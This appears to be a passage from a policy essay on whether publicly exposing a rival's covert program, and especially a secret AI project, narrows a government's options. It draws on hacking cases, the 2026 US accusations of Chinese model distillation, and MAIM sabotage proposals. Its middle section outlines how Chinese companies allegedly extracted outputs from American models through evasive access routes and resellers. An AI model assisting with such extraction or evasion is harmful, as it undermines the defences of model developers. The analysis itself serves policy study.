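| Russia released NotPetya, a destructive computer virus (February 2018) | Imposed sanctions a month later |
| Russia broke into government networks through software from the company SolarWinds (April 2021) | Imposed sanctions and expelled ten diplomats on the same day |
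| China was behind the hack of Microsoft's Exchange email servers (July 2021) | Imposed no sanctions, but unsealed charges against Chinese hackers over other intrusions |

None of these responses placed much of a burden on the United States, and none led to a wider confrontation. In 2015 Washington did even less about the theft of millions of personnel records from a federal agency. The director of national intelligence, James Clapper, called China the leading suspect and said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did".

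*Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) says that domestic pressure influences decisions about whether to accuse another country publicly. After a serious attack, American leaders face demands to respond, and the opposition may call them weak if they don't. In March 2016, for instance, the government indicted a group of Iranian hackers largely because big banks wanted a public response to attacks on their websites. Most of this pressure comes from the attack rather than from the government's statement about it. But Levite and colleagues warn that a public accusation may create demand for stronger retaliation than the government wants. They place this risk fourth in a rough ranking of twelve reasons not to accuse, but give no example of it.

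Limited responses such as indictments and sanctions have given the United States little leverage. Indictments rarely lead to arrests, and many of the people under sanctions have no significant ties to American banks. Levite and colleagues add that hackers and their employers may have grown used to exposure as it became routine. The best result came in 2015, when China and the United States agreed not to steal commercial secrets for the benefit of their companies. Many American analysts credit a combination of public accusations, indictments and threatened sanctions. China could accept the deal after public exposure partly because it applied equally to both countries and required no admission from China. Chinese hacking of American targets fell for a while but later returned to its earlier level.

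Cyberattacks are an imperfect guide to secret programs. An attack is often over when the government announces it, so no visible danger remains if it does little. If a factory or missile is still there a year later, critics can cite it as evidence that the government did too little.

### What kept the options open

In several of these cases, the disclosing government had already said, or made fairly clear, how far it would go. Biden's statement about troops is the clearest example. The survey finding that voters tolerate a leader who stays out as promised suggests why the statement protected him at home. A government can set such a limit and still keep some pressure on the rival if it rules out one response and names another that it is willing to carry out, as Biden did with sanctions.

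A limited response also helps if it is visible and the public sees it as a response to the problem. Sanctions and indictments met both conditions for hacking. In Israel's case, the exposure itself served as the response because it made Hezbollah move. Closer surveillance of Cuba in 1979 was harder to present as a response, because such a small measure was much less convincing after so large a complaint.

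When a government exposes a rival's activity, allies can share the response so that it does not have to confront the rival alone. In September 2023 American intelligence saw Serbia massing troops and heavy weapons near Kosovo, where NATO keeps peacekeepers. The White House declassified the details within two days. European governments put pressure on Serbia, Britain announced that it would send more troops, and Serbian forces began to pull back within days. However, Serbia was much weaker than NATO and might have given way to a private warning from the same countries. Allies also do not always help. Riemer found that other governments remained indifferent to Hezbollah's workshops even after Netanyahu's speech.

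When a government made no demand and set no deadline, critics had no date on which to declare that its policy had failed. This is partly why the INF dispute could drift for years. But saying nothing about the next step is not always enough. Biden had demanded nothing over the Chinese balloon in 2023, and Blinken's trip to Beijing still fell through. Americans could see the balloon overhead, unlike a Russian missile or a hacker in Shanghai, which few of them would ever see.

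These conditions may be effects of restraint as well as causes. A government that does not want a confrontation will choose mild words, look for modest measures and consult its allies. Biden and Israel's leaders showed that a government can expose a rival and still keep to a limit it has already chosen. Their cases are weaker evidence about a government that publishes first and works out its policy afterwards, as Carter's did over Cuba.

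## The United States' 2026 accusations against Chinese AI companies

The closest thing so far to the exposure of a covert AI project came in 2026, when the United States accused Chinese AI companies of secretly copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Developers worldwide use distillation, so American officials had to argue that the scale and deceptiveness of the Chinese companies' distillation made it theft.

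### From April to September

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the accusations in an April memo. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that President Donald Trump was about to visit Beijing, where he was expected to push for economic concessions. The visit went ahead in May. According to Security Management, a trade magazine, the memo said the government would tell American companies about attempts to copy their models, help them coordinate and work with them on defences. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the response "a little governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would scare Chinese labs.

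In the week of 20 July, Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, a Beijing company whose new model, Kimi K3, was drawing attention for its coding ability. According to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026), he said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. He described an internal platform that switched between access routes to avoid detection, and said Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. Moonshot replied that Kimi K3's gains came from the company's own changes to the model's design.

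Officials then began discussing investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when Chinese companies' distillation crossed the line into theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, and being listed could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services. The administration had now made a threat it would be expected to carry out, but Bessent kept a lot of discretion by setting no date and not saying who would decide when copying became theft.

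On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of resellers and "likely with Chinese government awareness". The advisory seems careless in places. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until late September 2025.

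The advisory was far more detailed than the July accusation but much less threatening. It recommended that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter the answers they gave to suspected copiers. Its summary accused the Chinese companies of malicious extraction and of breaking terms of use, but did not call this theft, and Bessent had made his threat conditional on theft. If publishing evidence pushes a government toward action, one would expect threats to grow with the evidence.

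Sixteen days later Trump received the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, at the White House. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) reports that the meeting launched an official US-Chinese dialogue on AI but left the two countries' competition over technology unresolved. Both of Trump's meetings with Xi went ahead despite the accusations of April and September, whereas Antony Blinken postponed his trip to Beijing within about a day of the Chinese balloon's appearance over Montana in 2023.

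### The penalties

As of early December, the U.S. government does not appear to have punished any of the six companies for distillation. In November it took two steps that could hurt Chinese AI companies, but it justified both on other grounds.

| Date | What the government did | The reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Named six companies and advised American firms on defences | Large-scale distillation |
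| 16 November | Required licences for sales of advanced chips to five countries, and required overseas data centers serving Chinese companies to identify their users | Chinese companies were renting chips abroad that they could not legally import |
| 24 November | Put seven companies in Southeast Asia on the Entity List, including a subsidiary of Alibaba | A risk that they would divert advanced chips |

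The November steps followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of sending restricted Nvidia chips to China. Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive the week before the new rule came out. Bessent had just said publicly that the Commerce Department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) described the department as rushing to appear tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

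The Commerce Department opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 but issued the rule only after its slowness had become news. This looks much more like an inaction cost than anything that followed the distillation charges, because journalists and another cabinet member had embarrassed American officials over their failure to act. Trump said that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have delayed the restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. He probably would not have said this publicly if he feared punishment for going easy on China.

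The Megaspeed affair explains the rule's timing better than the July accusation does, and a bill to close the same loophole had been before Congress since 2025. But the accusation may still have influenced the rule. Thailand, where Kratsios said Moonshot had found its chips, is one of the five countries. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that Bessent's department also helped write the rule, so he may have been carrying out his threat by other means.

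The link to the 24 November blacklisting is weaker still. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) lists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary alongside six Megaspeed affiliates, which had no part in the September advisory. The official notice, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), cites only a "significant risk" of diversion, not an actual diversion. Washington was evidently willing to blacklist a company on a suspicion about chips, yet it did not blacklist Moonshot after saying it had information that Moonshot had copied a model.

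The White House had been just as reluctant before it accused Moonshot. In June, Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reported that the White House had held back from blacklisting DeepSeek to avoid escalating tensions. It stood to lose China's suspension of new controls on rare earth exports, part of a one-year truce reached in October 2025 (ChinaFile, *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit*, 2026). In August, analysts quoted in The Star's *Will latest trade ‘speed bump’ slow China-US ties* (2026) thought that only a major action, or a breach of the other side's core interests, could stop the September summit. Blacklisting one of China's best-known AI companies might have met that threshold, but a public accusation did not.

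Fear of upsetting Beijing can't be the whole explanation, because Washington put an extra 12.5 percent tariff on Chinese goods that July. AI companies' own defences may have made penalties seem less urgent. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. The government could cite the delay as a result without sanctioning anyone, much as Benjamin Netanyahu could cite Hezbollah's emptied workshops.

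The copying had not stopped, however. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described it as broadening in China in mid-November. An exposure should put the most pressure on the government that made it in this situation, when everyone can see that the rival has carried on. After nearly four months, Bessent's threat had not led to the sanctions he mentioned.

### Who wanted more

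The clearest demand for penalties came from Congress. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report finding that much of China's apparent progress in AI rested on capabilities extracted from American models. One of its five groups of recommendations is headed "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The others cover topics such as building cheaper American models and finding out where Chinese ones are in use. The title of the select committee's own announcement, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), focuses on American dependence on Chinese models.

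The select committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had welcomed the chip rule four days earlier as "an important step", in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He had little reason to complain that a president of his own party had failed to carry out a threat. Potter and Baum think voters need robust opposition, but it was largely missing because the most vocal hawks on this subject were the president's allies. Senate bills sought more control over chip exports, including a requirement to track the chips, so they too would have done little about distillation itself.

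American industry was divided. Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February, five months before the White House did, and had linked the company to more than 3.4 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. OpenAI made similar charges. But nearly 200 American startups urged the government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily that relayed a statement by China's commerce ministry. The House committees found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy and that no American open model matched them at the price. Penalties that made those models scarcer would therefore have annoyed some of the voters and donors whom a president might hope to please by punishing China.

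### China's threats of countermeasures

China's commerce ministry answered the Moonshot accusation on 27 July. It accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", said the charge had no factual or legal basis, and promised "all necessary measures" if any action substantively harmed Chinese interests. The ministry answered the advisory on 9 September. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

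The ministry's September statement was a little firmer and named the act that would trigger a response, but it otherwise repeated the earlier one. Both complained of double standards, and both threatened to retaliate only if Washington acted, not merely for the accusation. The foreign ministry was milder on the same day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) quotes its spokeswoman rejecting "unfounded accusations or smears" and then calling for more cooperation between the two countries on AI. Beijing also went ahead with the summit. If the advisory made it harder for Chinese leaders to deal with Washington, the effect was too small to show.

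China does retaliate when the United States acts. In June, Washington expanded a list of companies it associates with the Chinese military, and China responded by barring exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, according to Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026). Two of the ten were rare earth producers. This recent retaliation gave American officials reason to believe the warnings of July and September.

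Those warnings probably made it harder for Washington to follow through. In the terms of the hidden-site example, the accusation seems to have made inaction only slightly more damaging politically, while Bessent's threat drew a public counterthreat that made acting riskier. China's leaders may also have made it slightly harder for themselves to back down, although a vague promise of trade countermeasures is a much weaker commitment than the explicit threats of force that Weiss and Dafoe studied.

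Washington presented the chip rule as a way to close a loophole in export controls rather than as a punishment for distillation, so Beijing could treat it as falling outside its September warning against such punishment. It is not known whether American officials chose the justification for that reason.

### How far the case applies

By Fearon's test, it seems unlikely that Trump would have done better to stay silent. Anthropic had already made the charge public, the members of Congress who wanted penalties would have wanted them anyway, and both summits took place. The accusations seem to have committed his government to very little, even though a cabinet secretary added a threat. Past accusations over hacking had often ended the same way. But the evidence about public opinion is indirect, and the administration may have only postponed penalties until it had less to lose.

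Exposing a covert AI project might produce much more pressure than these accusations. The six companies sell public products, and anybody could try Kimi K3 and judge how good it was. The government revealed how the companies had allegedly built their models, which is less alarming than revealing that a powerful model exists. The obvious victims of the alleged copying were a few rich American companies, which could partly protect themselves by changing how their own systems answered. That defense would not work against a hidden training site in China. The advisory claimed only that the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. It revealed no secret state project, so there was no site for Beijing to close and no deadline after which voters could see that it was still open.

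The administration chose to make these accusations and presumably expected to manage the reaction at home. A government that had to reveal something more frightening therefore could not count on the public being as indifferent. These accusations may still matter to a later government, as the 2014 one about Russia's banned missile did.

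## Whether exposing a covert AI project would narrow the options

The accusations of 2026 offer little precedent for a government that finds a rival secretly training a very powerful model. The most discussed proposal for such a case is for governments to threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects.

### The sabotage proposal

In early 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, assumed that a great power would sabotage a rival's project before it could produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. If each power expects this of the other, both should hold back. They called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

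Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that the threatened sabotage is meant to prevent a rival's action rather than retaliate for it. It can therefore deter even if nobody learns who carried it out. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. They want governments to tell each other which projects would bring which response, allow inspections and avoid fortifying their data centers. A worried government would start with mild interference and increase it in steps, giving the rival several chances to stop.

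Critics doubt that governments could detect such a project early. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centers, the easiest things to watch, are poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less equipment than competing American models. Governments could just as easily overestimate a rival's progress. Spies who saw China stockpiling chips might conclude that it was surging ahead when it was preparing a nationwide cloud service.

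Sabotage might also fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. Developers who notice tampering can restore an earlier copy of their model. In the war games the essay draws on, the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed both but didn't stop either. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that the saboteur has to fear retaliation. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

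Hendrycks and Khoja reply that delay is useful in itself, and that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make an AI race dangerous whether or not anyone adopted their proposal. The second point is fair. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other side does. In the model, the United States and China sabotage each other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. The payoffs assumed in such a simple model largely determine its result, but the result does suggest that sabotage could begin without a doctrine to justify it.

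### Where exposure would fall

MIRI orders the attacks from covert sabotage, through open cyberattacks and physical strikes, to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Public exposure damages no equipment, so it would rank below all of them by physical damage, beside the private warning, but the order changes if the steps are ranked by who can see them.

| Step | Would voters see it? | Could the rival act as if nothing had happened? |
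|---|---|---|
| Private warning | No | Yes |
| Covert sabotage | Not unless it leaked | Yes |
| Public exposure | Yes | Only by denying that the project exists |
| Open cyberattack | Yes | With difficulty |
| Physical strike on the site | Yes | Hardly, though Syria managed it in 2007 |
| Attack on other targets | Yes | No |

Exposure is the first step that both publics would see, and it makes the step before it, covert sabotage, riskier to use later. If the site's cooling system failed a month after the broadcast, everyone would suspect the government that exposed the project, and the rival's hawks would want revenge. A government that may want to use covert sabotage therefore has a reason to try it before publishing anything. The United States followed a similar order with the Syrian reactor, publicly disclosing it only after Israel's raid.

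Following the call for clear communication could also narrow a government's options if it communicates publicly. If it announces its escalation steps to the world, each becomes a red line, and even a broadcast that only describes the rival's project could then trigger one. If it explains the same steps in closed talks, its critics at home have no public statement to quote. Hendrycks and Khoja mostly describe dialogue between states, which is closer to closed talks, but a private threat lacks the extra credibility a government gains by publicly tying its hands.

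They add that a rival which carried on despite mild sabotage and refused inspections would confirm its hostile intentions, and that others could then justifiably consider "sober next steps". A government at that stage would want the support of its voters and allies, so it would probably publish its evidence to prepare them for a strike. Riemer, in *Official public intelligence disclosure as a tool of foreign policy*, sees disclosure as a way to get results short of war. The rival would have to guess whether its exposure was meant to prepare for a strike or to get results without one.

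### What is different about AI

Exposure can change a government's decision only if the decision was close. In the earlier example of the hidden site, the government would act without public pressure if the site's harm to it exceeded 14. Public exposure adds an inaction cost of 3, which lowers that threshold to 8. Exposure therefore changes the decision only when the harm is between 8 and 14.

Experts disagree widely about how much harm a rival's advanced AI could do. Hendrycks and Khoja think it might let one state disarm all the others. James Fearon, whose work on audience costs is central to this debate, is much less alarmed. He argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), that even very capable AI would not make it safe to attack a country with nuclear weapons. In Two Moonshots, a scenario from RAND's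 *Infinite Potential*, how seriously participants considered the riskier responses depended on what they thought the first country to succeed would gain. Officials' beliefs about the technology could therefore determine how a country responds before voters have any say.

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may be. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) warns that the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, may be neither distinct nor observable. The start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that improves AI, could be just as hard to date. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, so a rival could move gradually from AI-assisted to automated research.

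The AI researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over whether red lines would help. One said that the more concrete the line, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. A leader who exposes a project without drawing a red line keeps the inconsistency cost low, because they have promised nothing definite, but also makes it easier for the rival to carry on. Exposing a hidden building may tempt the leader to draw a concrete line by demanding that the site close. The rival could then close it, resume training elsewhere and say that it had complied.

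The public cannot easily judge the evidence of a covert AI project. Photographs of a warehouse will frighten few people, so a leader who releases them should at first face little public penalty for doing nothing, and the rival can deny everything with little harm to itself. A leader who wants the exposure to matter has to describe what the machines inside might do, and a more alarming description makes it harder to do nothing afterwards. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, advises the country that leads in AI not to oversell the technology's military power, because that frightens its rivals. Mueller also notes that governments have little influence on how people see this subject compared with companies that attract investors by promising enormous change. Company executives might therefore turn a leader's cautious statement into an alarming one.

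Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give an intelligence recursion, in which AI improves AI, months to years to produce superintelligence. MIRI regards a much faster one as plausible. If a project is exposed only six weeks before it finishes, the government that exposed it has to act almost at once or accept the result, because it cannot wait for public anger to fade, as governments often can, and sanctions will not hurt the rival soon enough. Once the model is finished, the rival can copy its files, so a strike on the building would no longer remove the danger.

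The rival has more to lose by stopping as its project nears completion, and it can win simply by offering to discuss inspections for six weeks. This feature of AI pushes both governments toward lock-in more than any other. Publishing earlier would leave more time, but the evidence would be weaker.

A government that exposes a covert AI project has few responses between sanctions and attack. A limited measure can satisfy voters only if they notice it, which rules out covert sabotage. Against China, the United States has already used much of its mildest tool, export controls, since Chinese companies could not legally import the most advanced chips even before the accusations of 2026. That leaves broader sanctions, which invite retaliation, and then an open attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest making the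 country's own AI industry more resilient instead of racing or striking. This would be visible and would threaten nobody, but voters might find better-protected data centers as unconvincing as closer surveillance of Cuba in 1979.

*A project that passes for ordinary industry.* In the same volume as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call AI a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses look alike and inspectors could not tell them apart without seeing commercial and military secrets. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training AI as normal business and bombing data centers as outrageous. These attitudes would reduce the pressure on the discloser to attack and make an attack politically riskier, since allies would be reluctant to support it.

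The effect on the rival depends on what the discloser demands. The rival government can avoid admitting that it backed down if it can say it has converted the site to commercial work. But if the demand sounds like an order to stop developing a whole industry, the rival's public may well see it as an attempt to keep the country poor, which makes giving in more humiliating.

An American president who called a Chinese project to automate AI research intolerable would be condemning something that American companies also intend to do. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most leading AI companies plan to automate their research. Beijing has already complained of double standards over the distillation charges. Replying that the American projects are private would not help much. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities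 of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power.

If the United States has similar projects, it will have a harder time recruiting allies, but it will also have something to trade. Inspections that also covered American sites would make it easier for the rival to agree, as the equal terms of the 2015 hacking agreement did for China. American companies would probably resist such inspections.

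Exposure could also speed up the race. Voters who learn that a rival has a secret AI project may demand a bigger project of their own rather than an attack. Participants in RAND's exercise often favoured more investment and looser energy rules for American AI companies, and discussed giving them access to secret data. Such measures are visible, popular with industry and much less dangerous in the short run than an attack. They would also remove nearly all of the inaction cost, which makes them the most likely result of exposure.

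They would also give the rival reason to think it was right to hurry. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, warns that fear of being second could lead each side to launch a system it knew was unsafe. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking a race. If they are right, exposing a single site and presenting it as proof of a national race could help start one.

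Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in her chapter of the volume that uncertainty about what rivals can do is the main danger, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Exposing a covert project would show everyone that the site exists, but it would reveal much less about how capable the system is. If the rival denies the accusation, the two governments will also have no shared understanding. Mutual inspections would do far more to reduce the uncertainty that concerns Kreps.

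### Fast-aging secrets and promises of restraint

A formal model presented at an academic conference in June 2026 predicts that governments will officially disclose each other's secrets more often. It weighs five kinds of benefit from disclosure against four kinds of drawback. In the model, the harm from revealing a collection method depends on how soon the method would have stopped working anyway, so a government loses little by revealing one when technology changes quickly. The model's historical cases run from 1950 to 2022.

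Suppose an intercepted cable gives a government information worth 1 unit a month. (These figures are illustrative and do not come from the model.) If there is a 2 percent chance each month that the rival will replace the cable, the government can expect 50 units from it in total. If the chance is 20 percent, it can expect only 5. The government might therefore protect the cable for years in the first case, but give it up for one useful broadcast in the second.

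The argument applies better to equipment than to people. An article in Lawfare draws the same distinction, noting that revealing methods does less damage than it used to, even if revealing sources does not. An engineer who spies from inside the hidden site could stay useful through several generations of chips. A disclosure that sacrifices little also gives the rival less evidence of how much the discloser cares. So if intelligence on AI projects does age quickly, governments may expose more of them, but each exposure would signal less and commit the government less, as seems to have happened with accusations of hacking.

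Patell and Guest study the different problem of how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use superior AI to destroy them. This problem also arises in any exposure, because the discloser is asking the rival to give up a project that the rival may see as its only protection against the discloser's AI.

Patell and Guest doubt that public promises would work. An aggressive government would gain so much from overwhelming superiority that it would promise restraint, wait until it was strong enough and then break its word. Its voters might not mind a broken promise to an enemy, particularly if they benefited, and other countries might be too weak to punish it. Even an honest promise may not last, because leaders change their minds or are replaced. Spending money in advance doesn't make a promise more credible, since an aggressive government would spend it too. Patell and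 Guest see more hope in material deposits that a government would forfeit if it broke its promise, but nobody has tried this on anything like the necessary scale.

They are more optimistic about a rival that is unsure whether AI can give anyone such superiority, or whether the United States would abuse it. Modest reassurance might be enough for such a rival. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

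The same reasoning limits how far publicity can push the rival into refusing. In the hidden-site example, the rival would lose 6 from a response and an extra 3 by conceding in public. Publicity therefore changes its answer from conceding to refusing only if the program is worth between 3 and 6 to it. If it believes that its survival depends on the program, it will refuse in private as firmly as in public. If it promised to stop, its promise would be as hard to believe as an American one. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret data centers might require tracking large amounts of a country's computing power.

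### Four ways to proceed

Suppose the discloser is fairly sure, but not certain, that the hidden site is training a dangerous model. The discloser could first warn the rival privately, publish its findings and announce a limited response, publish them and draw a red line, or keep quiet.

If the discloser warns the rival privately and the building turns out to house an ordinary cloud service, the discloser can drop the matter without having embarrassed anyone. If the suspicion is correct, the rival can move its chips to commercial work without ever admitting that it used them for anything else. The discloser could deliver the warning through official talks. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

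A private warning also alerts the rival that its site has been found. The rival can then disperse the equipment while diplomats talk, and if the model is nearly finished, it only needs to prolong the talks until the work is done. It can give private assurances whether or not it means to keep them, so the discloser will not know whether to believe them. The secret may also leak, as Carter's government found with the Soviet brigade. If that happened during the talks, the discloser would face both the inaction and concealment costs.

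A leader could expose the project and announce a limited response at the same time, following Biden's approach to Ukraine. The leader would reveal the site, rule out an attack and commit to a specific measure, such as sanctions that would end once inspectors had visited. This would protect the leader at home as it did Biden, and allies could share the response, but the sanctions would have to be ready on the day of the announcement. In August 2026, CNAS was still recommending that Washington run an exercise to work out when and how it might intervene against a Chinese project, so an American president who exposed one now might be devising the policy afterwards, as Carter did.

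But a limited response may be far too weak. MIRI argues that if a state expects lasting dominance from superintelligence, or expects a rival to dominate it, delays and costs alone are unlikely to deter it. Sanctions are milder still. Ruling out force also protects the leader at home better than it reassures the rival. If voters readily forgive a leader who breaks a promise to stay out, as the 2021 survey suggests, the rival has little reason to rely on that promise. It may prepare for an attack anyway, in which case the disclosing state will have given up leverage without doing much to calm the rival.

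Drawing a red line makes the most sense if the danger is extreme and there is still time to prevent it. Milder measures would then probably not change the rival's mind, and a public commitment that is hard to abandon makes the threat easier to believe. The line could be based on something other than the model's capabilities. MIRI recommends earlier limits that outsiders can monitor, such as a cap on how much computing power a country may concentrate. A government could also make concealment itself the red line and demand that the rival open the site to inspectors by a certain date. The rival could comply without giving up AI, and everyone could see whether it had.

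However, the discloser could commit itself to an attack that would not work. If sabotage only delays the project, the discloser would risk war, perhaps nuclear war, to gain a few months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence requires both governments to believe that sabotage or escalation is a substantial risk, and that improvements in chips and software are likely to make any such arrangement temporary. A rival that thought the threat was a bluff would carry on until the discloser had to choose between attacking and humiliation. Mueller observes that American and Russian leaders have often declined to carry out such threats in the past decade, so the rival would have some reason to expect a bluff. A red line is also the worst choice if the intelligence is mistaken, because the leader will have staked a reputation on a danger that does not exist.

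A government that stays silent keeps every other option open for a while. It can keep watching, improve its evidence and prepare sanctions with its allies. If it decides on sabotage, it can still deny responsibility. Silence also avoids giving the public in either country a reason to demand a faster race, and the government can adopt the resilience measures that Frelinger and Mueller recommend without mentioning the site. Silence looks best if Fearon is right that advanced AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence, because delay is then less dangerous.

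If Fearon is wrong, a government that stays silent could lose the only months in which anyone could have stopped the project. Silence also has less to protect than it once did if the methods that found the site will soon be useless anyway. Myrick's experiments suggest that the political penalty for concealment might be modest, unless the rival announced a finished system and a newspaper then reported that the government had watched the rival build it.
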